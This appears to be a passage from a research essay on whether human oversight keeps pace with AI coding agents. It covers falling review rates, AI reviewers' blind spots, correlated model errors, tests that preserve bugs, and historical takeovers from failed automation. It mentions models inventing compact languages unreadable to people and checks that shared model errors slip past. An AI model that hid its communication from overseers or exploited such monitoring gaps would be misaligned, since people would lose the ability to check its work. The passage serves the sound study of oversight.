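The training experiments with SimPy offer similar evidence. Sun and colleagues trained three small models on the same programs in either Python or SimPy and tested them on 164 programming problems. Two of the three did worse with SimPy, and one of those solved 5.9% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 10% with Python. Models that learned Python first and then SimPy did about as well as those that learned only Python, but they had seen every program twice. All three models were weak even for 2024, so this is only weak evidence that a language made for machines is harder for models to learn if they haven't first learned one made for people.

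Ustynov sees a difficulty with his own proposals. Bigger files and fewer layers might suit agents in principle, but models have learned from millions of examples arranged in the usual way and may make more mistakes with other arrangements.

Some of what suits machines should keep suiting people, however models learn. A 2,000-line file takes more reading than a 100-line one. Any reader, human or machine, has to guess what an unexplained code means and can't use a warning that isn't on the page.

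The rest could change, most directly through training. Fifty examples were enough to alter how two models laid out their code. As agents write more of the world's software, later models will also learn from code that no person wrote or tidied. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) describes models inventing compact symbolic languages for reasoning and for communicating with one another. The researchers asked the models to save tokens without losing accuracy, but did not ask them to keep the languages readable to people. Some of the results were close to ordinary language, and others were rigid and machine-like.

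Better models could weaken the agreement between what suits machines and what suits people, even without any new language. If an agent can work in a tangled program as safely and almost as cheaply as in a clean one, its owner has little reason to pay for tidying. Trivedi and Schmitt found equal pass rates, which suggests that this may already be true of short tasks, but they did not test whether small savings or mess accumulate over a year of work.

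Ustynov's short codes were expensive to use with a model that had never seen them. A company that used such codes every day could train its agents on them, and the agents might then read `PS|pf` as easily as "payment failed". The log would be cheaper to store and use, but a person investigating a failed payment would still need the key to read it.

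## Whether people are looking less closely

Readable code does little for oversight if nobody has time to read it. By Lopopolo's figures, the agents in OpenAI's repository produced about 2,300 lines per engineer every working day, counting documentation but not code they later replaced.

A study at Cisco helps estimate how long it would take to read them. For ten months ending in 2006, 50 developers there reviewed every change to a conferencing program. Based on their results, AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends reading no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes, when concentration drops. Someone who gets through more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. At 400 to 500 lines an hour, each OpenAI engineer would have had to read for about five to six hours a day, even before the team's output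 rose.

Reviewers had too much to read long before agents arrived. The Cisco developers covered 3.2 million lines in 2,500 reviews, an average of 1,280 lines per review, against the article's recommended maximum of 400. A few very large reviews may have raised the average. The maker of Cisco's review software did the analysis, so it had a product to sell.

People who read code faster mostly miss more errors. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) cites a 1991 study in which inspectors found errors in 3.7% of lines when they read 150 lines an hour, 1.5% at 450 and 0.8% at 750. That is about six errors an hour at every speed, though some inspectors may have read slowly because the code was bad. At a company described in *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020), developers checking their own code at over 700 lines an hour found 14% of the defects,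 while colleagues who read it at a little over 200 lines an hour found 68%. The difference is no doubt partly because people overlook their own mistakes.

### Comments in public repositories

To find out whether people still do the reading, Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in use, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Merged pull requests rose from about 54,000 in the first quarter of 2024 to 162,000 in the second quarter of 2026.

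They identified AI-assisted requests from the traces that agents leave: a note such as "Generated with Claude Code", an agent's own account as the author, or a branch name that begins with a tool's name. By the last quarter, 17% of requests had such a trace. The true share must be higher, because some tools leave no trace by default and some ways of merging code erase it.

The study followed 337 people who contributed regularly in all four quarters. The median amount of code they submitted per quarter rose from 6,260 lines to 17,720, an increase of 183%. The median more than doubled even among those with no detected AI use, so many of them may have been using AI too.

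Throughout the period, somebody other than the author reviewed about 80% of requests with no sign of AI. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted requests. That gap disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to projects with more contributors, so a few busy projects may account for it.

People were much less likely to review requests from the 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 requests in a single quarter, usually with the help of automation. They reviewed about half of these accounts' requests in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. But in repositories that were active in every quarter, the June figure was 44%, so other projects accounted for much of the fall. Bodkin and colleagues did not check what these accounts submitted, and some of it may have been routine updates that nobody needed to read.

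The largest change was in how much reviewers wrote. In early 2024 they left about four comments per thousand lines on the requests they reviewed. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of that level for AI-assisted requests and 46% for other requests.

### The same comments spread over more code

A fall like this could happen without anyone making less effort. Suppose a reviewer writes ten comments a week on the 1,000 lines a colleague submits. The colleague then starts using an agent and submits 183% more, or 2,830 lines a week. If the reviewer still writes ten comments, the number of comments per thousand lines drops to 35% of what it was, almost exactly the fall that Bodkin and colleagues found for AI-assisted requests.

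Their monthly totals make it possible to separate the size of the requests from the number of comments on each one.

| Reviewed requests | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines per request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

If reviewers had kept writing 1.45 comments per request, the larger requests alone would have reduced the rate to 47% of its old level for AI-assisted work and 61% for the rest. So most of the fall comes from the larger requests. But reviewers also wrote nearly a quarter fewer comments on each request, even though each contained much more code.

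Human reviewers may have had less to say, because AI reviewers now often comment first and the code itself may have improved. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which people rarely comment on. New projects with looser habits don't seem to explain the drop, because the rate for AI-assisted requests also fell to 36% in the 332 repositories active throughout.

It also isn't reassuring if reviewers are working as hard as ever. The inspectors in the 1991 study found about six errors an hour no matter how fast they read. If that holds for today's reviewers, a team that gets almost three times as much code and spends the same number of hours reviewing it will let more errors through, unless the new code contains far fewer of them.

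### Reviewers who approve more often

Researchers can also look for falling attention by following the same people over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents in public repositories during 2025. Between the early and late periods of each person's reviews, the share that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Approval rates rose for 52% of the reviewers and fell for 28%. Comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

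The requests did not get smaller over the year, and reviewers did not become more lenient with everyone. In the same repositories, approval of requests written by people fell from 38% in January to 29% in June. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people stop looking carefully at something that has rarely caused them trouble. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would approve more often but still inspect the code as thoroughly.

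But reviewers usually comment on what they want changed, so better code would produce more approvals and fewer comments even if people read every line. The agents did receive updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues found that approval rose with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the date, but reviewers gain experience as the months pass, so the two effects are hard to separate. The researchers accept that they cannot rule out better code as an explanation. The wording of the comments doesn't help much either, since half of the comments in the same collection of reviews had 11 words or fewer, according to *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026).

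Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found the opposite trend. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged requests from agents in their sample had no human review. By early 2026, about 14% had none, the same as for requests written by people. Both findings could be right, because a project that starts requiring review of every agent request will have fewer unreviewed requests even if its reviewers only glance at the code.

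The result also depends on who counts as a reviewer. If Priya asks an agent for a change and then approves it herself, she could be counted as a person checking a machine's work or as an author checking her own. This is common. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agents' requests had been examined only by the developer who asked for them, while 21.5% of people's requests had been examined only by their authors. Independent review was either more or less common for agents' work than for people's, depending on how they classified reviews like Priya's. Bodkin and colleagues count reviews from any account except the one that submitted the request. By that rule, Priya is a reviewer if the agent submits the change from its own account, but not if it uses hers.

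### Inside the AI companies

The companies that rely most on agents keep their main repositories private, so outsiders see only what those companies and their staff choose to publish. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

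The problem for reviewers, though, is the amount of code. Someone who spent 45 minutes a day reading a colleague's code in 2024 would need six hours to read eight times as much with the same care. Anthropic forecasts that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't keep up with Claude, and says later in the same article that it already is one inside the company. Many of its staff think Claude's code is now about as good as human code, including in how easily another engineer can understand and build on it. If they are right, the main obstacle to reviewing the code is finding the time to read it.

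Anthropic also reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often, and gives this as evidence that Claude's code works. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. But another Claude model judges success, and it counts a session as successful only if Claude clearly did the job without needing correction. Claude has no doubt improved, but engineers also make fewer corrections when they stop checking, and a session with an unnoticed error could be counted as a success. Bodkin and colleagues similarly argue that the number of interventions doesn't show whether people understood the code or kept asking for changes until the output looked right.

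Some staff at AI companies say they have largely stopped reading code. Daniel Selsam, the OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code, wrote that researchers were losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of work that models drive. His colleague roon said they had no choice but to have another copy of the model read the first copy's output. At Anthropic, one employee had written no code for about five months. In July 2026 Boris Cherny placed the company on the third of his "steps of AI adoption", where software reviews changes automatically and people step in only for exceptions.

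These statements show that some people at both companies work this way, but not how many. Selsam was writing a personal statement about the risks of AI, and Anthropic selected its employees' remarks from internal discussions. Someone who still reads every change has less reason to post about it.

### Code that people accept without understanding

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence, based on interviews with 20 people at 12 organisations between February and May 2026. All of them build agents for software work, and 18 also use agents in their own jobs. One had written no code for six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines.

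Several participants said code was piling up at review. One said a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had begun to give up reading them. Another organisation had a backlog of pull requests because people produced work quickly and didn't review all of it. At a third, AI-generated code was on course to grow from about four million lines a year to 15 million a month, and the participant there could not say what the extra code was worth.

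Reviewers elsewhere report similar pressure. In a survey described in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most reviewers said they had more requests to handle since AI-written ones became common. A quarter called careless AI-generated requests from newcomers a major problem.

The code could also be hard to follow. One participant in Lyu and colleagues' study said agents kept adding "if" statements to an already long block instead of reorganising it. Another found the same thousand lines in two places, along with a function that nothing used. The agent had left the old version in, so anyone reading the program had to understand both.

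Lyu and colleagues use "comprehension debt" more narrowly than most programmers do, to mean code that a team knowingly accepts before anyone can explain, change and maintain it safely. The team gets the code now and expects to deal with the consequences later. One participant knew there was a "landmine" in the AI-generated code but felt there was no choice but to keep going. Another said that you can move on once the code works, but when you later want to reorganise it, you can't find a place to start.

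These accounts are better evidence of lost understanding than any count of comments, because the participants say directly that they don't understand code they have accepted. They also build agents for a living, so they have little reason to exaggerate the drawbacks. But 15 of the 20 work at large technology companies, where people took up these tools early. Nobody tested the participants' understanding, and the interviews can't show how much accepted code people don't understand.

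Some teams deal with the debt by giving the maintenance back to an agent. When something breaks, the agent diagnoses and repairs it, and tests check that everything else still works. This keeps the program running but doesn't improve the team's understanding of it. In a follow-up survey of 80 people who build agents, 53.9% rated this practice as effective, the lowest score of the 12 practices in the study.

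One participant suggested that the team keep only the specification, the tests and the tools, and have an agent write the program again whenever the team needed a new version. About two-thirds of the survey's respondents thought this could work. People would then have to understand the specification and the tests, which may be much shorter than the program. But any unnoticed fault in them would return in each new version, as with Symphony's specification.

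### What people learned from reviewing

The number of comments people write when reviewing code can be a poor measure of how well they understand it. A developer who spent a morning planning a change with an agent may know exactly why it works and write no comments. A reviewer who asks for a clearer variable name in a payroll program adds to the comment count even if they don't know why the program treats part-time staff separately. Bodkin and colleagues accept this, and treat a falling comment rate as a reason to investigate, not as proof that understanding has declined.

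Code review may also have been less useful for catching faults than people assume. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents can take over the inspection of code, cites a study at Microsoft that found reviewers rarely caught deep logic errors. The study found that review mainly made code easier to maintain and helped colleagues learn about one another's work. This supports letting machines look for bugs, but it also means that a team that stops reviewing may see no rise in faults for some time while its members gradually lose track of what the others are building.

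An Anthropic employee described a similar loss outside code review. People there used to ask each other for small favours, such as help with getting a script to run, and each favour left behind "a little mutual awareness". Now they ask Claude instead, because it is faster and they don't have to return the favour. The repository studies would not detect this change, because the conversations that Claude replaced were never in a repository. To find out what a team still understands, someone would have to question its members about their own work, as Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors do.

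## Whether tests, sensors and AI reviewers catch what people caught

A team that stops reading its code can still test it, monitor it and have other agents review it. How well these checks replace reading depends on the kind of fault. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three very different mistakes from spring 2026.

One was a bug that broke a stated requirement. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, to save money. Instead, it kept deleting the reasoning at every later step, so Claude kept forgetting why it was doing things.

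Another was a fault in the requirement itself. Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning because long waits made the program look frozen. The code worked as intended, so no test of it could have caught the problem, which was that users preferred better answers to faster ones. The company reversed the change a month later.

The last fault was one nobody had thought to measure. Anthropic told Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions. Several weeks of testing showed no harm, but when the company later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop in performance.

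The deletion bug should have been the easiest to catch, since the code didn't do what its authors wanted. But it got past several human and automated code reviews and two kinds of test. Anthropic's staff also missed it while using Claude Code, but many of them had a different version from the public one. Users' complaints led the company to investigate. Anthropic later repeated the AI review with two models. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also see the related repositories, and the older Opus 4.6 did not.

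### What Anthropic's AI reviewer finds

Anthropic began selling its AI reviewer in March 2026. Several agents search a pull request for bugs in parallel, check the findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25.

According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, 16% of the company's pull requests received substantive comments before it began using an AI reviewer, and 54% did afterwards. The reviewer found issues in 84% of requests that changed more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues per request. For requests under 50 lines, it found issues in 31%, with an average of 0.5 per request. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. In one case the reviewer flagged a one-line change that would have broken a service's login checks, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have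 noticed the problem.

These figures show how much the reviewer comments and how often engineers object, but not how many bugs it misses. The 46% of requests without substantive comments may have been fine or contained bugs that nobody saw. The error rate also leaves out doubtful findings that engineers ignore without marking.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports less favorable results for AI reviewers in general. Developers in 300 open-source projects adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's error rate, because developers can reject a correct suggestion that isn't worth the trouble. Anthropic's reviewer may also be better than most, though the company has a commercial interest in reporting good results.

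In its June article, Anthropic estimated that AI review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a good result, because the company's engineers had missed all of these bugs. Some of the bugs the AI reviewer would also have missed may have been impossible to see in the code, for example if they appeared only when the service was busy.

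The estimate can't show what would happen if Anthropic stopped human review. Bugs that engineers caught in time never caused incidents, so the analysis left them out, and the AI reviewer might have missed some of them. In March 2026, a person still had to approve each change.

### Bugs that people caught and agents missed

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects. Half involved bugs that human reviewers had caught before the code was merged, and the rest involved bugs that people had found only later. The researchers gave each agent the original pull request without saying that it contained a bug, and counted a success if the bug was among the agent's first five findings.

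The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed.

| | Reviewers caught | Reviewers missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent caught** | 398 | 321 |
| **Agent missed** | 102 | 179 |

People and the agent caught 821 bugs between them. The agent caught 719, so a team that relied on it alone would have let through 102 that people had stopped. The researchers chose the even split, so the table doesn't show that people catch half of all bugs. It also leaves out bugs that nobody has found.

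*The End of Code Review* argues that agents can meet every goal of code review at least as well as people, and that keeping human approval only creates a queue. The 719 partly supports this, since agents were better than people at finding severe bugs and reliability problems. But people were much better at noticing faults that would make the code hard to maintain, which may not affect a team for months.

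The agents did worse on large pull requests and on bugs that they couldn't recognise from the changed lines alone. Yang and colleagues repeated the test on 800 tasks from two very large private repositories, where performance fell by up to 25.5%. Fewer bugs in those repositories were visible in the changed lines, but this explained only a fifth of the drop. The models may also have seen some of the public projects in training.

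The agents mostly read code and ran it in only about 8% of their steps. They sometimes assumed that code did what its description said. In a task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved code that didn't do what the pull request's description and a comment in the code said it was meant to do. A human reviewer could make the same mistake, and may do so more often as agents write more of the descriptions.

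The list of what agents miss will go out of date quickly. The best Claude model caught 47.7% of the bugs in February 2026 and 71.9% in July. Agents are already far ahead of people at finding security holes, where patience matters a lot. Anthropic reports that within weeks its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software, and that people now struggle to repair them fast enough.

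### Tests that approve the mistake

A test that an agent writes from existing code can preserve the code's faults, just as Symphony's specification could. If the payroll program underpays part-time staff, the agent might write the lower amount into the test as the correct result, and the test would then fail when somebody fixes the program.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models wrote tests for faulty code. On average, only 2.98% of the tests exposed the fault, by failing on the faulty version and passing on the corrected one. A low share is not surprising, because most tests of any program check something other than a particular fault. But the models also wrote substantially more tests that approved wrong behaviour when given the faulty code than when given the corrected code.

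Teams often judge their tests by coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that when models wrote tests from faulty code, coverage had little to do with whether the tests caught the bug. The payroll test could run every line and still expect the wrong pay. Giving the model a description of the intended behaviour helps, but *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that people still had to check the expected results.

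Tests written by people also miss a lot. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 pull requests from AI agents. METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the pull requests that passed the projects' tests. This estimate is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They often objected to code quality, but some pull requests broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the original problem.

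The agents used models from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments, so newer models would probably do better. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that a test written for one particular change may reject a different solution that works equally well.

### When checkers share a blind spot

Adding another checker helps most when it misses different faults from the existing ones. Suppose a program has 1,000 faults, the tests miss 200 of them, and an AI reviewer working alone would also miss 200. If the two sets of misses are independent, the reviewer will miss a fifth of the 200 faults that got past the tests, leaving 40 undetected.

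Suppose that 150 of the faults come from the same error about the tax rules, shared by the related models that wrote the code, the tests and the review. Both checks miss all 150. Each also misses 50 of the other 850 faults, and if those misses are independent, both checks miss about three of the same faults. Together they miss about 153 of the 1,000 faults, although each check still catches 80% on its own.

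| Checks | Faults left if misses are unconnected | Faults left with the shared misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 200 | 200 |
| Tests and an AI reviewer | 40 | 153 |
| Tests and two AI reviewers | 8 | 150 |
| Tests, an AI reviewer and a person | 20 | 76 |

The person in the last row catches only half of the faults but understands the tax rules. A second AI reviewer is more useful than this person unless it shares the misunderstanding, in which case it removes just three more faults, while the person removes about half of those remaining. StrongDM's held-out scenarios stop agents from tailoring code to a test, but if the agents and the model that judges the results misunderstand the task in the same way, the scenarios don't catch the resulting faults.

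Real models do fail together. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and combined the programs by majority vote. Groups of three or five programs gained only 43 to 44% of the reliability they would have gained if they had failed independently. When one model wrote every program in a group, the gain was below 30% of that amount. In the example above, the first AI reviewer removes 47 faults instead of 160, or 29% as many. Voting is not the same as reviewing, but these results suggest the example is not far-fetched.

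In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. This time agents wrote the programs, and 48 were good enough to test. Of a million sets of inputs, 429 made at least two programs fail, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of the faulty programs had the same geometry mistake. They needed the smallest circle containing three points but used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. The mistake appeared in programs by different companies' agents and in all three programming languages used.

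The programs people wrote in 1986 also failed together, often on geometry, so a human reviewer won't always catch what the machines missed. Still, a majority vote among three of the agents' programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

Using a reviewer model from a different company might also help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents written by Claude. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of them, while two by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not clearly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Some of the records behind the Claude results are also incomplete. Better models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate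 models overlapped more.

### A healthcare platform that its operator could not read

Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, studied someone who had to rely on tests and AI reviewers because she had no formal training in software engineering. She used Claude to build a platform that a healthcare practice uses for scheduling, payroll and help with notes. It also does work users don't see, such as backups and access control. The researchers interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

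She described each feature and approved a plan before the agent wrote any code. The change then had to pass the tests and a review by a separate agent that had not seen the first agent's conversation. She tried the change on a private copy of the platform and decided whether to release it. Other agents periodically audited larger parts of the system. For difficult decisions, she put the same question to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, none of which saw the others' answers.

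She left the code and most of the technical review to agents. They reread a rulebook at the start of each session and could suggest new lessons for it, but she decided which to keep. She also decided what went into use, and kept the agents from accessing the practice's live data.

Incidents and reviews gradually produced a long list of checks. Ferris and Bonilla compared it with 84 items from published security guidance and US health-privacy rules that nobody had consulted when making the list. The list covered 69 of them (82%). That is impressive for someone without training, although Claude may have learned the guidance from its training data. Having a check for a problem doesn't prove that the check works, and the study doesn't report how many bugs the reviewing agents caught or missed.

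Several checks failed. Some backup monitors confirmed that steps in the process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so if 90 checks had passed and ten had never run, it would have shown 100%. In the most serious failure, a monitor misclassified a long job as broken and disrupted the platform by repeatedly trying to repair it.

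All of these problems were in parts of the system she could not see herself. She could open the scheduling page and tell whether it worked, but a good backup and a useless one looked the same to her. She learned to test the checks by causing a fault on purpose and making sure the right check failed. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. The habit is sensible, but she could only cause faults that she or an agent had thought of, and the agents that wrote and reviewed the code were all Claude models.

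### Track inspectors and gas detectors

Like a test, a sensor can find only the kinds of fault that someone chose to look for. Railways offer one of the few measured comparisons between machines and human inspectors. Inspectors travel along the track and look for problems, while automated systems measure its geometry, such as the distance between the rails. The railway magazine Trains cites an industry association's figure that automated inspection on BNSF, a large American railway, found 200 geometry defects for every one that people found by eye. On the track in these automated inspection programmes, the association's defect ratio fell from 3.08 to 0.24, presumably because crews repaired what the machines found. The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology* reports that manual inspection found 0.01 defects per 100 miles over two years, while machines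 combined with less frequent visual checks found 4.54.

Machines should be best at finding this sort of fault, because the distance between the rails has an exact limit and nobody can reliably see that they are a few millimetres too far apart. The 200-to-1 figure covers only geometry, so it doesn't show whether machines would notice a blocked drain beside the track. Union officials told The Hill that inspectors who know a stretch of track well can spot subtle changes, but the railways' figures don't measure that ability.

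The US government has accepted part of the railways' case. The rail regulator approved a five-year trial in December 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025). Trains' *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections* explains that railways taking part may cut visual inspections from twice a week to once if machines measure the track at least once a month. They must report any derailment on that track within 24 hours.

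Gas leaks are harder to detect, because a leak can happen anywhere and the gas has to reach a detector. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that detectors on offshore installations detected only about 60% of leaks over eight years. The data date from the 1990s, and detectors have improved since. HSE's *Acoustic leak detection* gives a similar figure of 65% and explains that in a well-ventilated area the gas may never become concentrated enough to set off an alarm. Neither source explains how the other leaks were found. An acoustic detector picks up the sound of a leak, as a worker nearby might, so the gas doesn't need to reach it.

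### Too many alarms

Each new sensor can also raise false alarms. HSE noted that low sunlight, fog and reflections affected many older gas detectors. Suppose a plant has 2,000 sensors and each gives one false alarm every 100 days. The control room would get 20 false alarms a day. If a real fault happened once a month, the staff would deal with about 600 false alarms for each real one, and would soon expect every alarm to be false. Making the sensors less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but the sensors would then miss more small leaks. Letting software respond to the alarms would save the staff time, but on the healthcare platform an automatic response to a false alarm caused the disruption.

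AI reviewers can create the same problem for engineers. Even if almost every finding is correct, someone has to decide which ones matter. An engineer with 70 pull requests a week would have 35 findings to consider at Anthropic's average for small changes, and 525 at its average for large ones. The average pull request in OpenAI's repository was between the two sizes.

Ranking the findings makes this easier. In Yang and colleagues' tests, 89% of the bugs that agents found were among their first three findings. But with ten findings instead of five, Opus 5 caught 86% of the bugs that reviewers had found, up from 79.6%. An engineer with 70 requests a week who read only the first three findings on each would still have up to 210 to judge, and would be tempted to let another agent judge them.

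## Whether people can take over when automation fails

Some faults will get past every test, sensor and reviewer, and then someone has to step in. To take over, people have to notice the fault, understand it and have the means to act, all before it does serious harm.

Suppose the cooling fails in a food warehouse and the stock will spoil in four hours. Staff notice a warning after 20 minutes, take 90 minutes to trace it to a pump, and need two more hours to connect the spare. They save the food with ten minutes left. They would lose it if the warning went to an inbox that nobody reads, if the only person who understood the pump had retired, or if there was no spare. Being quick at two of the three steps rarely makes up for failing the third completely, unless people can safely stop the machine first and investigate afterwards.

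### Switching the power back on in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off the electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), written by security specialists for the electricity industry, reconstructs the attack. The attackers got in through infected email attachments, stole passwords and apparently spent more than six months inside the companies' networks, where they learned to use the operators' control software. At one company, they began disconnecting substations at about 3:35 p.m.

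The staff noticed almost at once. Sobczak and Behr (2016), in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, describe workers at the three companies watching the substations go offline. They couldn't stop the shutdowns because the attackers had locked them out of their workstations.

The attackers had planned to obstruct the recovery too. They wiped computers, scheduled backup power supplies to switch off, and flooded at least one call centre with thousands of calls. They also overwrote the software in the substation devices that passed on commands from the control room, so an operator who got a workstation running again still could not have used it to reconnect those substations.

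But the companies' crews went to the substations and restored the supply by hand, and the company attacked at 3:35 had its power back after three hours. SANS and E-ISAC called the response impressive. The control systems took much longer to recover. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA based on interviews with staff, reports that all three companies were still running under constraints about two months later.

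Automation had made the attack possible, since operators could open the breakers at many substations remotely and so could anyone with their passwords. The attack did less damage than it might have because the companies had kept manual switching as well. CISA advises owners of such systems to practise safely running or shutting down their equipment as if the control system were counteracting their actions.

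### Paper orders at Norsk Hydro

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees, had to do something similar across 40 countries. On 19 March 2019, ransomware (software that locks a computer's files until the owner pays) spread through the company's network. Hydro disconnected its plants from one another, refused to pay, and began rebuilding its systems from backups.

The locked files and ransom note made it obvious what had happened. The company was slower to notice the intruders, who had got in months earlier. The ability to respond varied from plant to plant. Smelters kept going with more manual work. In the division that shapes aluminium into products such as window frames, most units were back to 70% to 80% of normal production after a week, but the unit that made building systems had almost stopped.

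The BBC reported that long-retired workers came back to some plants to help run the lines the old way, which suggests that some of the knowledge needed had already left the company. Ten or twenty years later, Hydro might not have found anyone who still had it. Manual working was also expensive. Hydro estimated that the attack cost 300 to 350 million kroner in the first week and 550 to 650 million (roughly $65 million to $75 million) over the first half of the year.

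### Fire in a warehouse without aisles

Ocado's robotic warehouse at Andover, in southern England, had no older way of working to return to. The warehouse caught fire in the early hours of 5 February 2019. Ocado traced the fire to an electrical fault in a battery-charging unit, which ignited a robot's plastic lid. Around 200 firefighters were at the site at the height of the fire, but it was still burning two days later and destroyed the warehouse. Ocado recorded about £110 million in exceptional costs for that half-year, mostly because of the fire.

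In a warehouse with aisles, a worker might find the burning shelf and use an extinguisher on it. On a grid like Ocado's, people cannot reach most of the stock, and a fire among the bins can be hard to see from the top or the edge, so detection depends mainly on sensors. Water from above has to run down between full bins, many of which are made of plastic.

The fire service needed a way to reach the fire, not an understanding of the software that ran the grid. A button that stopped every robot would have protected anyone who went onto the grid, but it would not have cleared a path to the burning bins.

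Andover provided about a tenth of Ocado's capacity, and the company moved some of Andover's orders to other warehouses. Ocado therefore fell back on its other warehouses, rather than on people who could pick the groceries by hand. That can work well if only one warehouse fails, but it doesn't help if the same fault stops all of them, as a bad software update might.

### $460 million in 45 minutes

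Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, even though its staff were at their desks with working computers and full access to the system that failed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in a 2013 order against the company.

Knight had written new software for sending customers' orders to the stock exchanges, and a technician copied it to seven of the eight servers that needed it. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the setting that had once switched this function on. When orders arrived that morning, the eighth server ran the old function, which kept buying and selling because it no longer detected when it had filled an order. It made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders.

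Knight had a chance to notice before trading began. That morning, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails containing an error message that named the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Once the market opened, Knight's staff knew that something was badly wrong but did not know what. They suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. All eight servers then had the old function, and the losses grew faster. Knight could have disconnected the whole system from the market, but it had no adequate procedure for deciding when to do that, so staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading.

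Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. Even if an engineer had needed only 15 minutes to compare the servers and find the one that differed, the firm would have lost about $150 million during the search. In this case, stopping trading first would have saved far more than understanding the fault sooner.

### Buying time with circuit breakers

When events are too fast for people, another option is to slow them down. Stock exchanges do this with circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when prices move too far. In the United States, if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading normally stops for 15 minutes. The same happens at 13%, and at 20% the market closes for the day. These rules halted trading four times in March 2020. Because the exchanges set the thresholds in advance, nobody has to recognise a crash or decide whether it is serious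 enough to halt trading.

Very short pauses can help too. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Regulators later found that prices in one important futures market steadied just after an automatic five-second pause. The pause was too short for anyone to investigate, and it seems to have worked by giving buyers' orders time to arrive, so it is weak evidence that a halt helps people understand a fault.

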